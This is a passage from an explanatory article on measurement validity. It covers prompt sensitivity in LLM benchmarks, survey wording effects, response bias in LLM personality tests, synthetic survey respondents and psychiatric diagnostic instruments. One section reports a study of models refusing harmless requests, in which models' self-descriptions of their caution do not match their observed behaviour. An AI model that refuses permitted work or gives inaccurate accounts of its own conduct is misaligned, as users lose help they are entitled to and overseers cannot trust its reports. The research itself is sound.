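They then had people mark a sample of the answers from all six benchmarks. All 12 templates led to the same verdict, right or wrong, on only 73% of the questions, and on only 52% in GPQA, the hardest science benchmark. Although average accuracy was very steady, whether a given question was answered correctly often depended on the template. A company choosing between models can rely on the average, but the 73% figure is more relevant to a patient who asks a single medical question.

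Two studies from autumn 2026 show how much the choice of wordings matters. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) has models decide whether to deal first with a living being or an object. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote the study's 285 questions under strict instructions, which included keeping the options in the same order, and two other models removed any doubtful rewrites. On the remaining 262 questions, four recent models showed no statistically reliable shift. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), by contrast, trained a program to find paraphrases that cause mistakes. On one set of factual questions that GPT-5 had first answered correctly, a single paraphrase led to a wrong answer 9.8% of the time, and at least one of several did so 25.3% of the time.

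Both results can be right, because the first concerns careful, neutral rewordings and the second is closer to a search for the worst case. The second also covers only questions that GPT-5 got right the first time. Some of those answers were probably lucky, and a few would have been wrong if the researchers had repeated the original question. Repeating each question word for word would show how many.

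It is also unclear how much increasing a model's size reduces its sensitivity to the prompt. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that larger models in the same series were less sensitive, and that adding one worked example to the prompt reduced sensitivity substantially. But *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which reviews earlier work, cites a case in which the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 varied slightly more between prompts than the smallest.

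### How many forms are enough?

The number of forms a tester needs depends mainly on the system-by-form component, which in turn depends on which forms the tester has agreed to count. In the next table, every test has 100 items in total, V(system) is 25 and V(residual) is 400. The system-by-form component might be 20 for a mixture of symbols, stories and charts, and 2 for careful paraphrases.

| Forms | Items in each | Coefficient if V(system by form) is 20 | Coefficient if it is 2 |
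|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

If the forms are only paraphrases, adding a second one helps little, and the money would be better spent on more items. If the forms differ as much as charts and stories do, one form is a poor basis for any general claim, and the tester needs about ten to match the result for a single paraphrase in the other column.

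A tester can estimate the variance component for prompts in a pilot study, but the estimate is very rough if the pilot uses few forms. In Kishore's simulation, four prompts gave an estimate of 0.053, with a confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore therefore recommends six to ten checked paraphrases. The forms should also resemble a random sample from the universe of forms, which ten paraphrases by one language model probably don't.

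A high coefficient doesn't make a test valid. Kishore built a bias into the simulated marks, so that the models gave longer answers higher marks than human raters did. With four prompts and three models, the coefficient was 0.93 and the average marks agreed well with the human raters'. Neither figure revealed the bias, which showed up only when Kishore compared the gap between the models' marks and the human marks with the length of each answer. More prompts would not have removed the bias, because the models favoured long answers with every prompt.

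## Inferring attitudes and traits from survey answers

Survey researchers and psychologists can't mark an answer to "Do you worry a lot?" right or wrong, so they have to look for other evidence that answers reflect an attitude or trait. Answers should be consistent, so people who say they worry a lot should say so again next month. Answers should also show known-group differences, such as patients in treatment for anxiety reporting more worry than other people. Reported worry should predict behaviour, such as getting up to check that the door is locked. Finally, the same people should report a lot of worry however the researcher words the question.

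Each kind of evidence can mislead. Someone who says yes to every question gives perfectly consistent answers, and anyone who knows what anxious patients are supposed to be like could reproduce the group difference by pretending to be anxious.

### "Forbid" and "allow"

In 1941, Donald Rugg reported that 75% of respondents said the United States should not allow public speeches against democracy. When the question was whether the country should forbid such speeches, only 54% said yes. Not allowing a speech is the same as forbidding it, so the two figures should have been about equal. According to Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, Rugg explained the difference by saying that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more obvious.

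Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz proposed a different explanation in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, based on four experiments with 1,008 German adults. They argued that indifferent people say no to both questions, because they neither want a ban nor positively want to permit the speeches. Rugg's figures would fit a population in which 54% want a ban, 25% want to allow the speeches and 21% don't mind:

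"Yes, forbid" = 54%

"No, don't allow" = 54% + 21% = 75%

This arithmetic alone doesn't support the explanation, because a researcher could account for any gap in this direction by assuming an indifferent group of the right size. The researcher has to identify the indifferent people separately and check whether they produce the gap.

Bregje Holleman (1999) ran two correlational experiments, one on environmental issues and one on ethnic groups, to test whether the verbs "forbid" and "allow" lead people to consult different attitudes or to express the same attitude differently. In *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, Holleman concludes that people translate similar attitudes into different answers, and that neither wording is more valid than the other. If so, the percentage who say yes is a poor guide to how many people favour a ban, although either question could still be used to rank people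 by tolerance.

Rugg's effect is very robust. *Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) reports that it appeared in 36 replications across ten countries and seven languages. The paper itself tests a wording effect that generalizes less well. In 1974, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans whether a person should be allowed to make a speech against churches and religion. When they asked whether the person should be allowed "the freedom to speak", approval rose from 65.8% to 71.7%.

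Silber and colleagues repeated this experiment with 23,370 people in 11 countries. The effect appeared in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six. They conclude that mentioning freedom helps only where people especially value it.

### The order of questions and answers

Earlier questions can also change an answer. In 1948, 37% of Americans said that communist reporters should be allowed into the United States to send news home. Among people who were first asked whether a communist country should admit American reporters, the figure was 73%. They apparently felt obliged to treat both sides equally. In a later project with 36 samples, the effect was statistically significant in only 36% of the tests but very clear when the researchers pooled the data.

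The order of the answer options can also affect people's answers. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people favour early options when they read a list and late ones when they hear it, though some researchers think the effect is too small to matter in personality questionnaires. Survey researchers usually deal with it by giving different people the options in different orders.

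Showing each option first half the time makes the average fairer but doesn't remove the problem. Suppose 10% of people always pick the first option, and the rest split 60 to 40 in favour of A. A gets 64% when it comes first and 54% when it comes second. The average is 59%, slightly closer to an even split than the true 60%. Nobody can tell which individuals just picked the first option.

Language models can favour particular answer positions much more strongly. In one experiment that Didenko and colleagues describe, GPT-4 chose the option in the same position up to 92% of the time. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) therefore proposes that a personality test is reliable for a model only if the model gives the same answers when the options are reordered.

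### Agreeing with opposite statements

*Acquiescence* is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate that the effect in human surveys is about 10%. A questionnaire that contains only statements such as "I worry about things" can't detect acquiescence, because a high score could come from someone who worries or from someone who tends to agree.

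Adding an opposite statement separates the two. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use the example of "I keep my cool". If F is the answer to the worry item and R the answer to the opposite item, both from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), their formulas are:

trait = 3 + (F − R) / 2

response bias = (F + R) / 2 − 3

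| Respondent | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Trait | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worries a lot | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Agrees with everything | 5 | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| Worries slightly and tends to agree | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | +0.5 |
| Disagrees with everything | 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 |

The first two respondents look identical on the worry item alone. The second respondent's answers contain no information about worry, so the trait estimate of 3 doesn't mean that this person worries an average amount.

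Agreeing with both statements in one pair isn't enough to show acquiescence, because a person who worries about money for weeks but stays calm in emergencies could honestly agree with both. Questionnaire designers therefore use many pairs, hoping that such exceptions will average out.

### Stable attitudes or answers made on the spot

Whether a wording effect is an error depends on whether people had an attitude before the interview. In 1964, Philip Converse questioned whether they did, using a group of Americans who had answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many switched sides between interviews, yet their 1956 answers predicted their 1958 and 1960 answers about equally well. If people had been gradually changing their minds, a correlation of 0.4 over two years should have dropped to about 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, over four.

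Converse concluded that on some issues a minority had firm opinions and most other people answered more or less at random. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that most people have stable opinions, and vague questions make their answers unreliable. The two explanations are hard to tell apart. Suppose opinion on a yes-or-no question is evenly divided, and answers from any two interviews correlate at 0.4.

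| Pattern of answers | 40% have fixed opinions, 60% answer at random | Everyone has a fixed opinion but expresses it only 82% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer in two interviews | 70% | 70% |
| Same answer in three interviews | 55% | 55% |
| Two yeses and two noes in four interviews | 22.5% | 13.5% |

With three interviews, as Converse had, the two explanations predict exactly the same results for a question like this. A fourth interview would separate them, as long as people didn't just remember what they said last time.

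In a third account, published in 1992, John Zaller argued that people hold many considerations about an issue, often conflicting ones, and answer by averaging those that come to mind. Someone may think that atheists have a right to speak, that religion deserves respect and that public speeches cause trouble. Adding "freedom" to the question brings the first thought to mind. That person could sincerely oppose the speech under one wording and support it under the other. On this account, the person has no truer answer that a better question would reveal.

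Someone who believes in stable attitudes would explain a wording effect as a change in the threshold for giving an answer. People's attitudes stay the same, but they need to be more hostile to a speech to say "forbid" than to say "don't allow". Ranking people from least to most tolerant should then give the same order under both wordings. If wording instead changes which considerations come to mind, it should affect some people more than others.

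Holleman's conclusion fits the stable view of "forbid" and "allow". The results from 11 countries fit Zaller's account of "freedom" better, since a word can hardly remind people of a value they don't hold. But these countries differ in many other ways, and the experiment shows only average changes. Both views could easily be right about different questions, or about different people answering the same question.

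### Estimating the quality of a question

If people have something stable to report, researchers can estimate how much of an answer reflects it. Willem Saris and colleagues developed a method based on the multitrait-multimethod matrix. They ask about several topics, such as satisfaction with the government, the economy and democracy, and use several answer scales for each. Answering every question on every scale would annoy people and encourage them to repeat their earlier answers. So the researchers randomly assign people to groups, give each group only two of the scales, one early in the interview and the other near the end, and combine the groups in one statistical model.

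The model splits each answer in two steps:

answer = *r* × true score + random error

true score = *v* × attitude + *m* × reaction to the scale

When every variable has a variance of 1, *r*² is the reliability and *v*² is what Saris calls the validity, the share of the true score's variance that comes from the attitude rather than the scale. The question's quality is the product of its reliability and validity.

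Suppose the question "How satisfied are you with the way democracy works in your country?", answered from 0 to 10, has a reliability of 0.80 and a validity of 0.90.

Attitude (quality): 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72

Reaction to the scale: 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08

Random error: 0.20

So 72% of the variation in answers reflects satisfaction with democracy. Suppose a question about the economy has the same figures and uses the same scale, and answers to the two correlate at 0.50. Reactions to the shared scale contribute 0.08 of that, so the correlation between the attitudes is:

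(0.50 − 0.08) / 0.72 ≈ 0.58

Correcting only for unreliability would give 0.50 / 0.80, or about 0.63, because it would count people's habits with 0-to-10 scales as part of the relationship.

These experiments are expensive, so Saris and colleagues also built the Survey Quality Predictor. Researchers enter a planned question's characteristics, such as its topic, wording and number of answer options, and the program predicts its reliability, validity and quality from the results of thousands of earlier questions. Comparisons of question forms have generally found that asking "How satisfied are you?" works better than asking people whether they agree that they are satisfied, which encourages them to agree whatever their actual view (acquiescence).

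"Validity" here is much narrower than construct validity. If most people hear "democracy" and think of the current prime minister, they will do so on all three scales. The attitude the model estimates will then be their opinion of the prime minister, and the question may still get an excellent quality estimate.

### Comparing different groups

A question can work well within each of two groups and still be useless for comparing them. *Measurement invariance* is the condition that a test relates to its construct in the same way in every group. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, write it as:

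F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

Here x is the answers, w is the trait and v is the group. The equation means that once we know someone's trait, also knowing their group doesn't help us predict their answers any better.

Suppose people from two countries answer "I like to go to parties" as follows:

Country A: answer = 1 + 0.5 × extraversion

Country B: answer = 2 + 0.5 × extraversion

When a survey asks about enjoying parties, a person with an extraversion of 4 might answer 3 in country A and 4 in country B, perhaps because parties in country B are mostly family dinners. Within either country, higher answers still indicate more extraversion. But a researcher who compares the two countries' average answers may wrongly conclude that people in country B are more extraverted.

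Psychologists test for invariance in stages. *Configural* invariance requires the same items to belong together in each group. *Metric* invariance also requires the same slopes (0.5 in the example), and *scalar* invariance requires the same starting points as well. The example passes the first two stages and fails the third. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), nobody should compare groups' average scores until the test passes the third stage, or a similar one for answers in ordered categories. *Position* (2025), which opposes using human tests to evaluate AI, applies the same requirement to comparisons between people and models.

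*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) argues that testing language models for invariance is irrelevant, because invariance often fails between human cultures and we can't expect models to do better. The point about cultures is fair, but a failed test between two cultures is a reason not to compare their averages, and the same applies to models. The objection is stronger when a researcher only wants to know whether a model can act out a personality convincingly.

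### Models that agree with both statements

Researchers often say that language models agree with both a statement and its opposite. The finding goes back to Sühr and colleagues, who in 2023 gave three models a 50-item personality test that over a million people had taken online. They reversed the scores on items worded in the opposite direction and measured *agree bias*, the average score on ordinary items minus the average on the reversed ones. Someone who always chose 5 would have an agree bias of 4, whereas the human average was close to zero.

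GPT-4 had an agree bias of 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had about 1.5. Agree bias is twice the response bias in the worry example, so GPT-4 was 0.3 points too agreeable per answer and the other two were about 0.75 points too agreeable. GPT-4's result was not statistically significant because it exceeded the agree bias of only 89% of people.

Sühr and colleagues then gave the models a different test, the BFI-2, and asked them to play 100 characters. In people, the test's items form five groups, known as the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. None of the models reproduced this pattern. The researchers conclude that the test isn't invariant between people and models. They couldn't run the usual comparison of slopes and starting points because the five-group pattern found in people fitted the models' answers too badly.

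Meyer and colleagues studied the problem with 56 models and a 300-item test. People who agree more with statements of a trait should agree less with the opposite statements. In nearly 21,000 people, the correlation between the two sets was between −0.69 and −0.82 for each of the Big Five. Across the models, it was between +0.61 and +0.81. In their model of the answers, this correlation (ρ) gives the share of the differences between respondents that comes from response bias:

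share due to bias = (1 + ρ) / 2

For neuroticism, that is (1 − 0.82) / 2 = 9% for people and (1 + 0.68) / 2 = 84% for models.

Some models preferred high numbers and others low ones, so a general eagerness to please doesn't explain the bias. The bias also made bad measurements look reliable. Across 29 personality and risk-taking measures, the models' answers were highly consistent when all or nearly all the items were scored in the same direction, but consistency fell to about zero when half were reversed. On average, commercial models had roughly half the bias of open-weight ones.

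The 84% describes differences between models, not the size of the bias in any one of them. If developers trained every model to be equally calm, even a small bias would account for nearly all the remaining differences in neuroticism scores.

Braun reports an apparently different result, that models tend to answer "no" whether that means agreeing or disagreeing. Five models classified legal texts by answering questions such as "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" A consistent respondent says "yes" to exactly one of these, so the percentages of "yes" answers to the two forms should average 50%. The table gives the figures for English, calculated from Braun's counts.

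| Model | Yes to "agree" | Yes to "disagree" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% |

Four of the five models said yes too often. Braun concluded the opposite by comparing each "no" count with how often the model chose the second option, such as "void", in a neutral version of the question. But answering no to the "disagree" question means choosing the first option, so the comparison is wrong for that question. The inconsistent answers may also come less from agreeableness than from misreading "disagree", which seems likely for a model that says yes to that question 92% of the time.

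### One tendency behind 45 questionnaires

Models may also react to the content of the items in ways that questionnaires aren't designed to measure. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, values, empathy and well-being. They summarised each model's answers to each questionnaire as one score and looked for patterns across the scores. One dimension explained 47.1% of the variance, and 32 of the 45 scores had a correlation with it above 0.5 in absolute value.

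This dimension seems partly to reflect how willing a model is to claim an inner life. Models at one end more readily agreed with statements about feelings, bodily sensations and inner speech. To test this interpretation, the researchers asked the models to answer as a typical human, which lets a model describe feelings without claiming them. They then scored each model on the items where this instruction reduced disagreement between models, giving the most weight to the items with the largest reductions. These scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the models' positions on the dimension.

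Human raters also judged 289 of the items. Items about inner life tended to fall toward one end of the dimension and socially desirable items toward the other, but six rated properties together explained only 22% of the differences between items. The 47.1% may also overstate how much the questionnaires share, because each summary score kept only the main pattern in a questionnaire.

A low empathy score could therefore mean that a developer trained the model not to claim feelings. It is weak evidence of how the model will treat a distressed user. Even models from the same company can differ greatly on this dimension. GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.3, a gap of nearly two thirds of the range across all 50 models.

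### Self-description and behaviour

These problems could arise because the questionnaires were written for humans. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) therefore used 300 new items about things that models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, and the answers formed five very consistent scales. Contreras then collected 2,500 ordinary responses from the same models, and 151 people rated a sample of them for the five qualities that the scales measure.

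| Scale | Correlation between self-description and human ratings |
|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | 0.18 |
| Deference (withholds judgment) | −0.10 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses) | −0.14 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.10 |
| Verbosity (preambles, disclaimers) | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.09 |

Unreliable ratings can't explain the low average correlation, because correlations of about 0.55 to 0.78 were possible even with the raters' disagreement. The raters agreed most about guardedness, but self-descriptions didn't help predict those ratings. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded. With only 25 models, the results for single scales are imprecise, and the correlation for verbosity could be due to chance.

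Contreras also compared items that asked models directly about a tendency with items that described a situation and offered four possible responses. The models' rankings on the two kinds of item were unrelated (an average correlation of −0.07). Reading a few dozen of a model's responses is a better way to judge how cautious it is than asking it.

Using another model as the judge may not solve the problem. Self-descriptions of responsiveness correlated 0.53 with ratings by three language models but only 0.18 with human ratings. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.04). If the difference is real, developers who checked self-descriptions only against the models' ratings would wrongly think they had validated them.

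### Models as stand-ins for survey respondents

Some researchers ask a model to answer as a particular kind of person, hoping to save the cost of a survey. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested this in *Plausible but Not Valid*, using 263 Lithuanian employees' answers to 68 questions about their work and attitudes to change. They gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees, including age, education and job, and had the models fill in the same questionnaires.

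The models reproduced known-group differences well. Changing only a profile's role between manager and non-manager shifted the answers by an average of 0.49 standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. Changing the gender had very little effect, and the real employees showed no clear gender difference either. These results are weak evidence that a model can represent individual managers, because it can learn from ordinary text that managers tend to be more engaged at work.

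The artificial answers did badly on other checks. The models used less of the answer scale than people did, and a simple program could tell nearly all the artificial respondents from real ones. A statistical model built from the artificial answers and tested on real employees did worse than predicting the average for everyone (R² = −0.14, compared with 0.28 when built from human answers).

The researchers also combined several comparisons into a similarity score from 0 to 1. The best language model scored 0.81. A statistical program that imitated the spread and correlations of other employees' answers scored 0.82, and the real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89. The statistical program needs real survey data, so a language model might still help where none exist, such as when trying out a draft questionnaire, though nobody could then check whether the model's answers were good.

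### When the answer format reverses the ranking

Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested three small models on 360 questions about gender stereotypes. In one question, a girl finds her maths class too easy and a boy is afraid of failing, and the model must say who is bad at maths. Other questions don't give enough information to answer, so "undetermined" is correct. The models chose from a list, rated their agreement with statements, or answered in their own words.

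Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three when it chose from a list and the least biased when it wrote its own answers. This may be because free text gives a model more ways to avoid answering, and the language model that sorted the answers put refusals and vague replies in the "unknown" category, which counts as unbiased. On the maths question, for example, Mistral 7B chose the boy from the list, but in its own answer it wrote that the text didn't directly indicate that the boy was bad at maths. The rating scales could also hide bias, because strongly stereotyped and strongly counter-stereotyped ratings cancelled out in the average.

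In *GYROval*, by contrast, 20 models always chose between two options, and their order on cultural values stayed much the same when the researchers changed the role or topic. So did the order of the 11 models that they also tested in Russian and at a second randomness setting. The scores could shift by more than 20% of the scale, however. Didenko and colleagues avoided mixing formats partly because an earlier study of 14 models had found almost no relation (a median correlation of 0.04) between the values a model reported on a questionnaire and those in its free-text responses to situations. A ranking can therefore be stable within one answer format and reverse in another. Someone worried about what a chatbot will write to its users should test it in free text, and have people check how the refusals and vague answers were scored.

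## Inferring a disorder from symptoms

Psychiatrists also use answers to questions as evidence of something they can't observe. They ask a patient about mood, sleep and appetite, much as a teacher sets several items to test one skill. A doctor who suspects influenza also considers symptoms, such as a fever, a cough and aching muscles, but can have a swab tested for the virus. The test result doesn't depend on how many symptoms the patient has, so researchers can use it to find out how many people with these symptoms are infected and to identify infected people who feel well.

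According to *Challenges for Artificial Intelligence in Recognizing Mental Disorders*, no clinically useful biological marker can confirm a diagnosis of major depression. Psychiatrists rely on criteria such as those in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which lists the symptoms of each disorder and how many of them a patient must have. Van Loo and Romeijn (2015), in *Psychiatric comorbidity*, point out that the manual therefore both defines a disorder and serves as the instrument for detecting it. In most sciences, the definition and the instrument are partly independent, so researchers can use one to correct the other.

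### Three models of a disorder

There are at least three ways to understand the relation between depression and its symptoms.

| Model | What depression is | Why insomnia and fatigue often occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | An unobserved condition that produces the symptoms | The condition produces both |
| Definition | A name for having enough of the symptoms | The definition doesn't explain it |
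| Network | A set of symptoms that cause and maintain one another | Insomnia causes fatigue |

The common-cause model treats depression like influenza, as a condition that causes its symptoms. This fits Borsboom's view that a test is valid only if an attribute causes its scores. On the definitional model, depression is more like socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from things like income and education. Socioeconomic status doesn't cause a person's income, and similarly, "she can't sleep because she is depressed" would explain nothing if being depressed just meant having symptoms like insomnia.

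A definition can still describe something real. Van Loo and Romeijn made up two disorders and looked for them in data on 7,072 Dutch adults. At some point in their lives, 1,923 people had met the definition of the first (depressed mood and insomnia), 1,675 had met the second (anxiety and poor concentration), and 1,084 had met both. If the two were unrelated, about 455 people should have met both (1,923 × 1,675 / 7,072). Different definitions would have given different totals, but the researchers' choice of definitions didn't affect how often the four symptoms occur in the same person.

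### Does insomnia cause fatigue?

The common-cause model usually assumes *local independence*, which means that symptoms are unrelated among people who have the same level of the underlying condition. If everyone with depression had it to the same degree, this would require:

P(insomnia and fatigue | depression) = P(insomnia | depression) × P(fatigue | depression)

Suppose 60% of people with depression have insomnia and 70% have fatigue. Under local independence, 0.60 × 0.70, or 42%, should have both. But poor sleep makes people tired. If fatigue affects 90% of those with insomnia and 40% of the rest, 70% still have fatigue overall, but 54% have both.

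In *Bridging Perspectives*, Tomba and Tomei (2024) report that Borsboom raised this kind of objection to the common-cause model because diagnostic criteria often describe one symptom as leading to another.

A defender of the model can reply that some people are more depressed than others. Suppose half the patients have severe depression and all of them have both symptoms. In the mild half, 20% have insomnia and 40% have fatigue, and the two are unrelated. Overall, 60% have insomnia, 70% have fatigue and 54% have both, as before, although insomnia has no effect on fatigue. To decide between the explanations, a researcher would have to compare people who were equally depressed, but the usual way to judge that is to ask about their symptoms.

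### A network of 120 symptoms

Researchers who favour the network model often draw it as a diagram. Each symptom is a point, and a line joins two symptoms if they are still associated after the analysis allows for all the others. *The Network Structure of Symptoms of the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (Boschloo, van Borkulo and colleagues, 2015) presents such a diagram for 120 symptoms of 12 disorders, based on interviews with 34,653 American adults.

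The result broadly matched the manual. Within each disorder, between 65% and 100% of the possible pairs of symptoms were connected, compared with at most 7.5% of the pairs linking one disorder's symptoms to those of all the others. But connections varied within a disorder. In depression, 93 of 136 pairs were connected. Insomnia was connected to agitation but not to slowed movement, while sleeping too much showed the opposite pattern. Boschloo and colleagues conclude that symptoms aren't interchangeable and that counting them loses information.

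A serious problem is that the interviewers asked about the other symptoms of depression only if someone reported low mood or loss of interest. The researchers recorded the skipped symptoms as absent, which filled in 49% of the data. This can create associations between symptoms. Suppose 20% of people pass the screening question, and half of these have insomnia and half have poor concentration, with no relation between the two. After the researchers fill in the gaps, 10% of the whole sample has each symptom and 5% has both. If the symptoms were unrelated across the whole sample, only 1% would have both.

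The analysis also allowed for answers to the screening questions, which should remove some of this effect. Boschloo and colleagues still accept that, for 45 of the 120 symptoms, the method may have created connections within disorders and obscured connections between them. They found a similar structure among 985 people who were missing less than 20% of their answers, but only 50 people had answered every question, too few to analyse separately.

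It is also unclear how well such networks replicate. *A Cross‐Cultural Comparison of ICD‐11 Complex Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Symptom Networks* describes two earlier studies of post-traumatic stress disorder that looked for the most central symptoms, those with the strongest connections to the rest. Both identified negative emotions about the trauma and reactions to reminders of it, but only one identified detachment from other people, and only the other identified reckless behaviour. By contrast, *Borderline personality disorder symptom networks across adolescent and adult clinical samples* found a similar network in three groups of patients, so networks may replicate better for some disorders than for others.

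A network also depends on which symptoms the researcher includes, as *Specificity of psychopathology across levels of severity* acknowledges. Chronic pain can disturb sleep and exhaust people, so if the questionnaire leaves it out, insomnia and fatigue may look directly connected. Pettersson (2023), in *Opportunities of measuring hierarchical models of psychopathology*, adds that interpreting the connections as causal requires assuming that the answers contain no measurement error and that no unmeasured factor, such as shared genes, affects several symptoms. Both assumptions seem unrealistic.

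### 227 ways to have depression

The manual's current edition lists nine symptoms of major depression. A patient needs at least five of them for two weeks, including at least one of the two core symptoms, depressed mood and loss of interest or pleasure. The number of combinations with five or more symptoms is:

C(9, 5) + C(9, 6) + C(9, 7) + C(9, 8) + C(9, 9) = 126 + 84 + 36 + 9 + 1 = 256

Some of these contain neither core symptom, so all their symptoms come from the other seven:

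C(7, 5) + C(7, 6) + C(7, 7) = 21 + 7 + 1 = 29

That leaves 256 − 29 = 227 qualifying combinations. Each patient meets at least five of the nine criteria, so any two patients must have at least one criterion in common. But some criteria include opposite symptoms, so two people with the diagnosis may not share a single symptom, as *Depression sum-scores don't add up* points out. The table shows one such pair.

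| Criterion | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood (core) | Yes | No |
| Loss of interest or pleasure (core) | No | Yes |
| Change in weight or appetite | Weight loss | No |
| Change in sleep | Insomnia | Sleeps too much |
| Agitation or slowed movement | No | Slowed movement |
| Fatigue | Yes | No |
| Worthlessness or guilt | Yes | No |
| Poor concentration or indecision | No | Yes |
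| Thoughts of death or suicide | No | Yes |

Most of the combinations occur in patients. *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers* (Lorenzo-Luaces, Buss and Fried, 2021) cites a study of 1,566 psychiatric outpatients that found 170 of the 227. Counting the parts of compound symptoms separately, including opposites, raises the number of possible combinations to as many as 10,377.

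The number of symptom combinations doesn't show that these patients have different conditions. A pupil can get at least five out of nine percentage items right in 256 ways, but that doesn't mean there are 256 skills. A single disease that gave each patient a random selection of its symptoms would also produce many combinations.

It is more of a problem if the symptoms behave differently from one another. Boschloo and colleagues cite research in which individual symptoms of depression had different risk factors and different consequences. For example, agitation or slowed movement was the only symptom associated with generalised anxiety disorder. *Mood Instability and Irritability as Core Symptoms of Major Depression* found that the nine symptoms don't measure a single attribute. The researchers got a more uniform set by dropping four of the nine and adding mood instability and irritability.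 But the new set was a less consistent measure, scoring only 0.58 on a common index of reliability, compared with about 0.7 for the original nine.

The manual also has labels for supposedly more uniform kinds of depression. Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues tested one of them, "melancholic", which requires features such as a loss of pleasure and waking early. They found 646 different combinations of symptoms among 1,053 melancholic patients and 891 among 1,443 others. That is about 0.6 per patient in both groups, so symptoms varied about as much among melancholic patients as among the others.

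### Seven scales with 52 symptoms

Depression questionnaires differ in the symptoms they cover, although researchers often use one and assume that another would have done as well. Eiko Fried's *The 52 symptoms of major depression* (2017) compared the content of seven common scales. Together they covered 52 symptoms, of which only 12% appeared in all seven scales and 40% in just one.

Fried measured the overlap between two scales by dividing the number of symptoms they share by the number that appear in either scale. Two scales with ten symptoms each, five of them shared, have an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33. The average overlap for the seven scales was 0.36, and individual pairs ranged from 0.26 to 0.61.

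These figures depend on what counts as the same symptom. If "can't fall asleep" and "wakes too early" both count as insomnia, the scales overlap more. *Observer-Independent Assessment of Content Overlap in Mental Health Questionnaires* used a language model to group the items and found an average overlap of 0.57 for adult depression questionnaires.

How much low overlap matters depends on which model of depression is right. If one condition causes all 52 symptoms, two scales with different content can measure it equally well, and their agreement would be better evidence of that condition than agreement between two nearly identical scales. If depression is just the total number of symptoms on a list, scales with different lists define different things. If the symptoms cause one another, a treatment that mainly improves sleep may look effective on a scale with three questions about sleep and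 much less effective on a scale with one.

### Questionnaire or interview?

The way a researcher assesses depression also affects how common it seems to be. The PHQ-9 is a questionnaire with one item for each of the manual's nine symptoms. Patients score each item from 0 to 3 by how often the symptom has bothered them in the past two weeks, and doctors usually follow up totals of 10 or more. The SCID is an interview in which a trained clinician applies the diagnostic criteria. The clinician can rephrase questions and asks about things the questionnaire leaves out, such as medical conditions that cause similar symptoms.

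*Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence* (Levis, Benedetti and colleagues, 2020) combined 44 studies in which 9,242 people, mostly patients in healthcare settings, had taken both.

| Method | People classified as depressed |
|---|---|
| PHQ-9, total of 10 or more | 24.6% |
| SCID interview | 12.1% |

The questionnaire finds more cases partly because many mild symptoms can add up to 10. Someone who scores 1 on eight items and 2 on the ninth reaches the cutoff, but has only one symptom on more than half the days. Levis and colleagues explain that doctors use the cutoff for screening, so it is set to include many people who turn out not to have depression. Suppose 121 of 1,000 people have depression according to the interview. If the questionnaire flags 85% of them and 16% of everyone else, it will flag about 103 people with depression and 141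 without.

Raising the cutoff to 14 reduced the average difference between the two methods to half a percentage point. But in individual studies, the questionnaire's figure ranged from 19 points below the interview's to 30 points above it, and nothing the researchers examined, such as age, sex or type of clinic, explained the variation. Someone who gives the questionnaire to a new group therefore can't convert the result into the figure an interview would have given.

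Two methods can also give similar totals but pick out different people. *Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)* describes a survey of 4,483 German adults. A stricter way of scoring the PHQ-9, requiring five frequent symptoms, classified 2.7% as depressed, and an interview called the CIDI classified 3.9%. Only 1.5% met both standards, less than a third of the 5.1% who met at least one.

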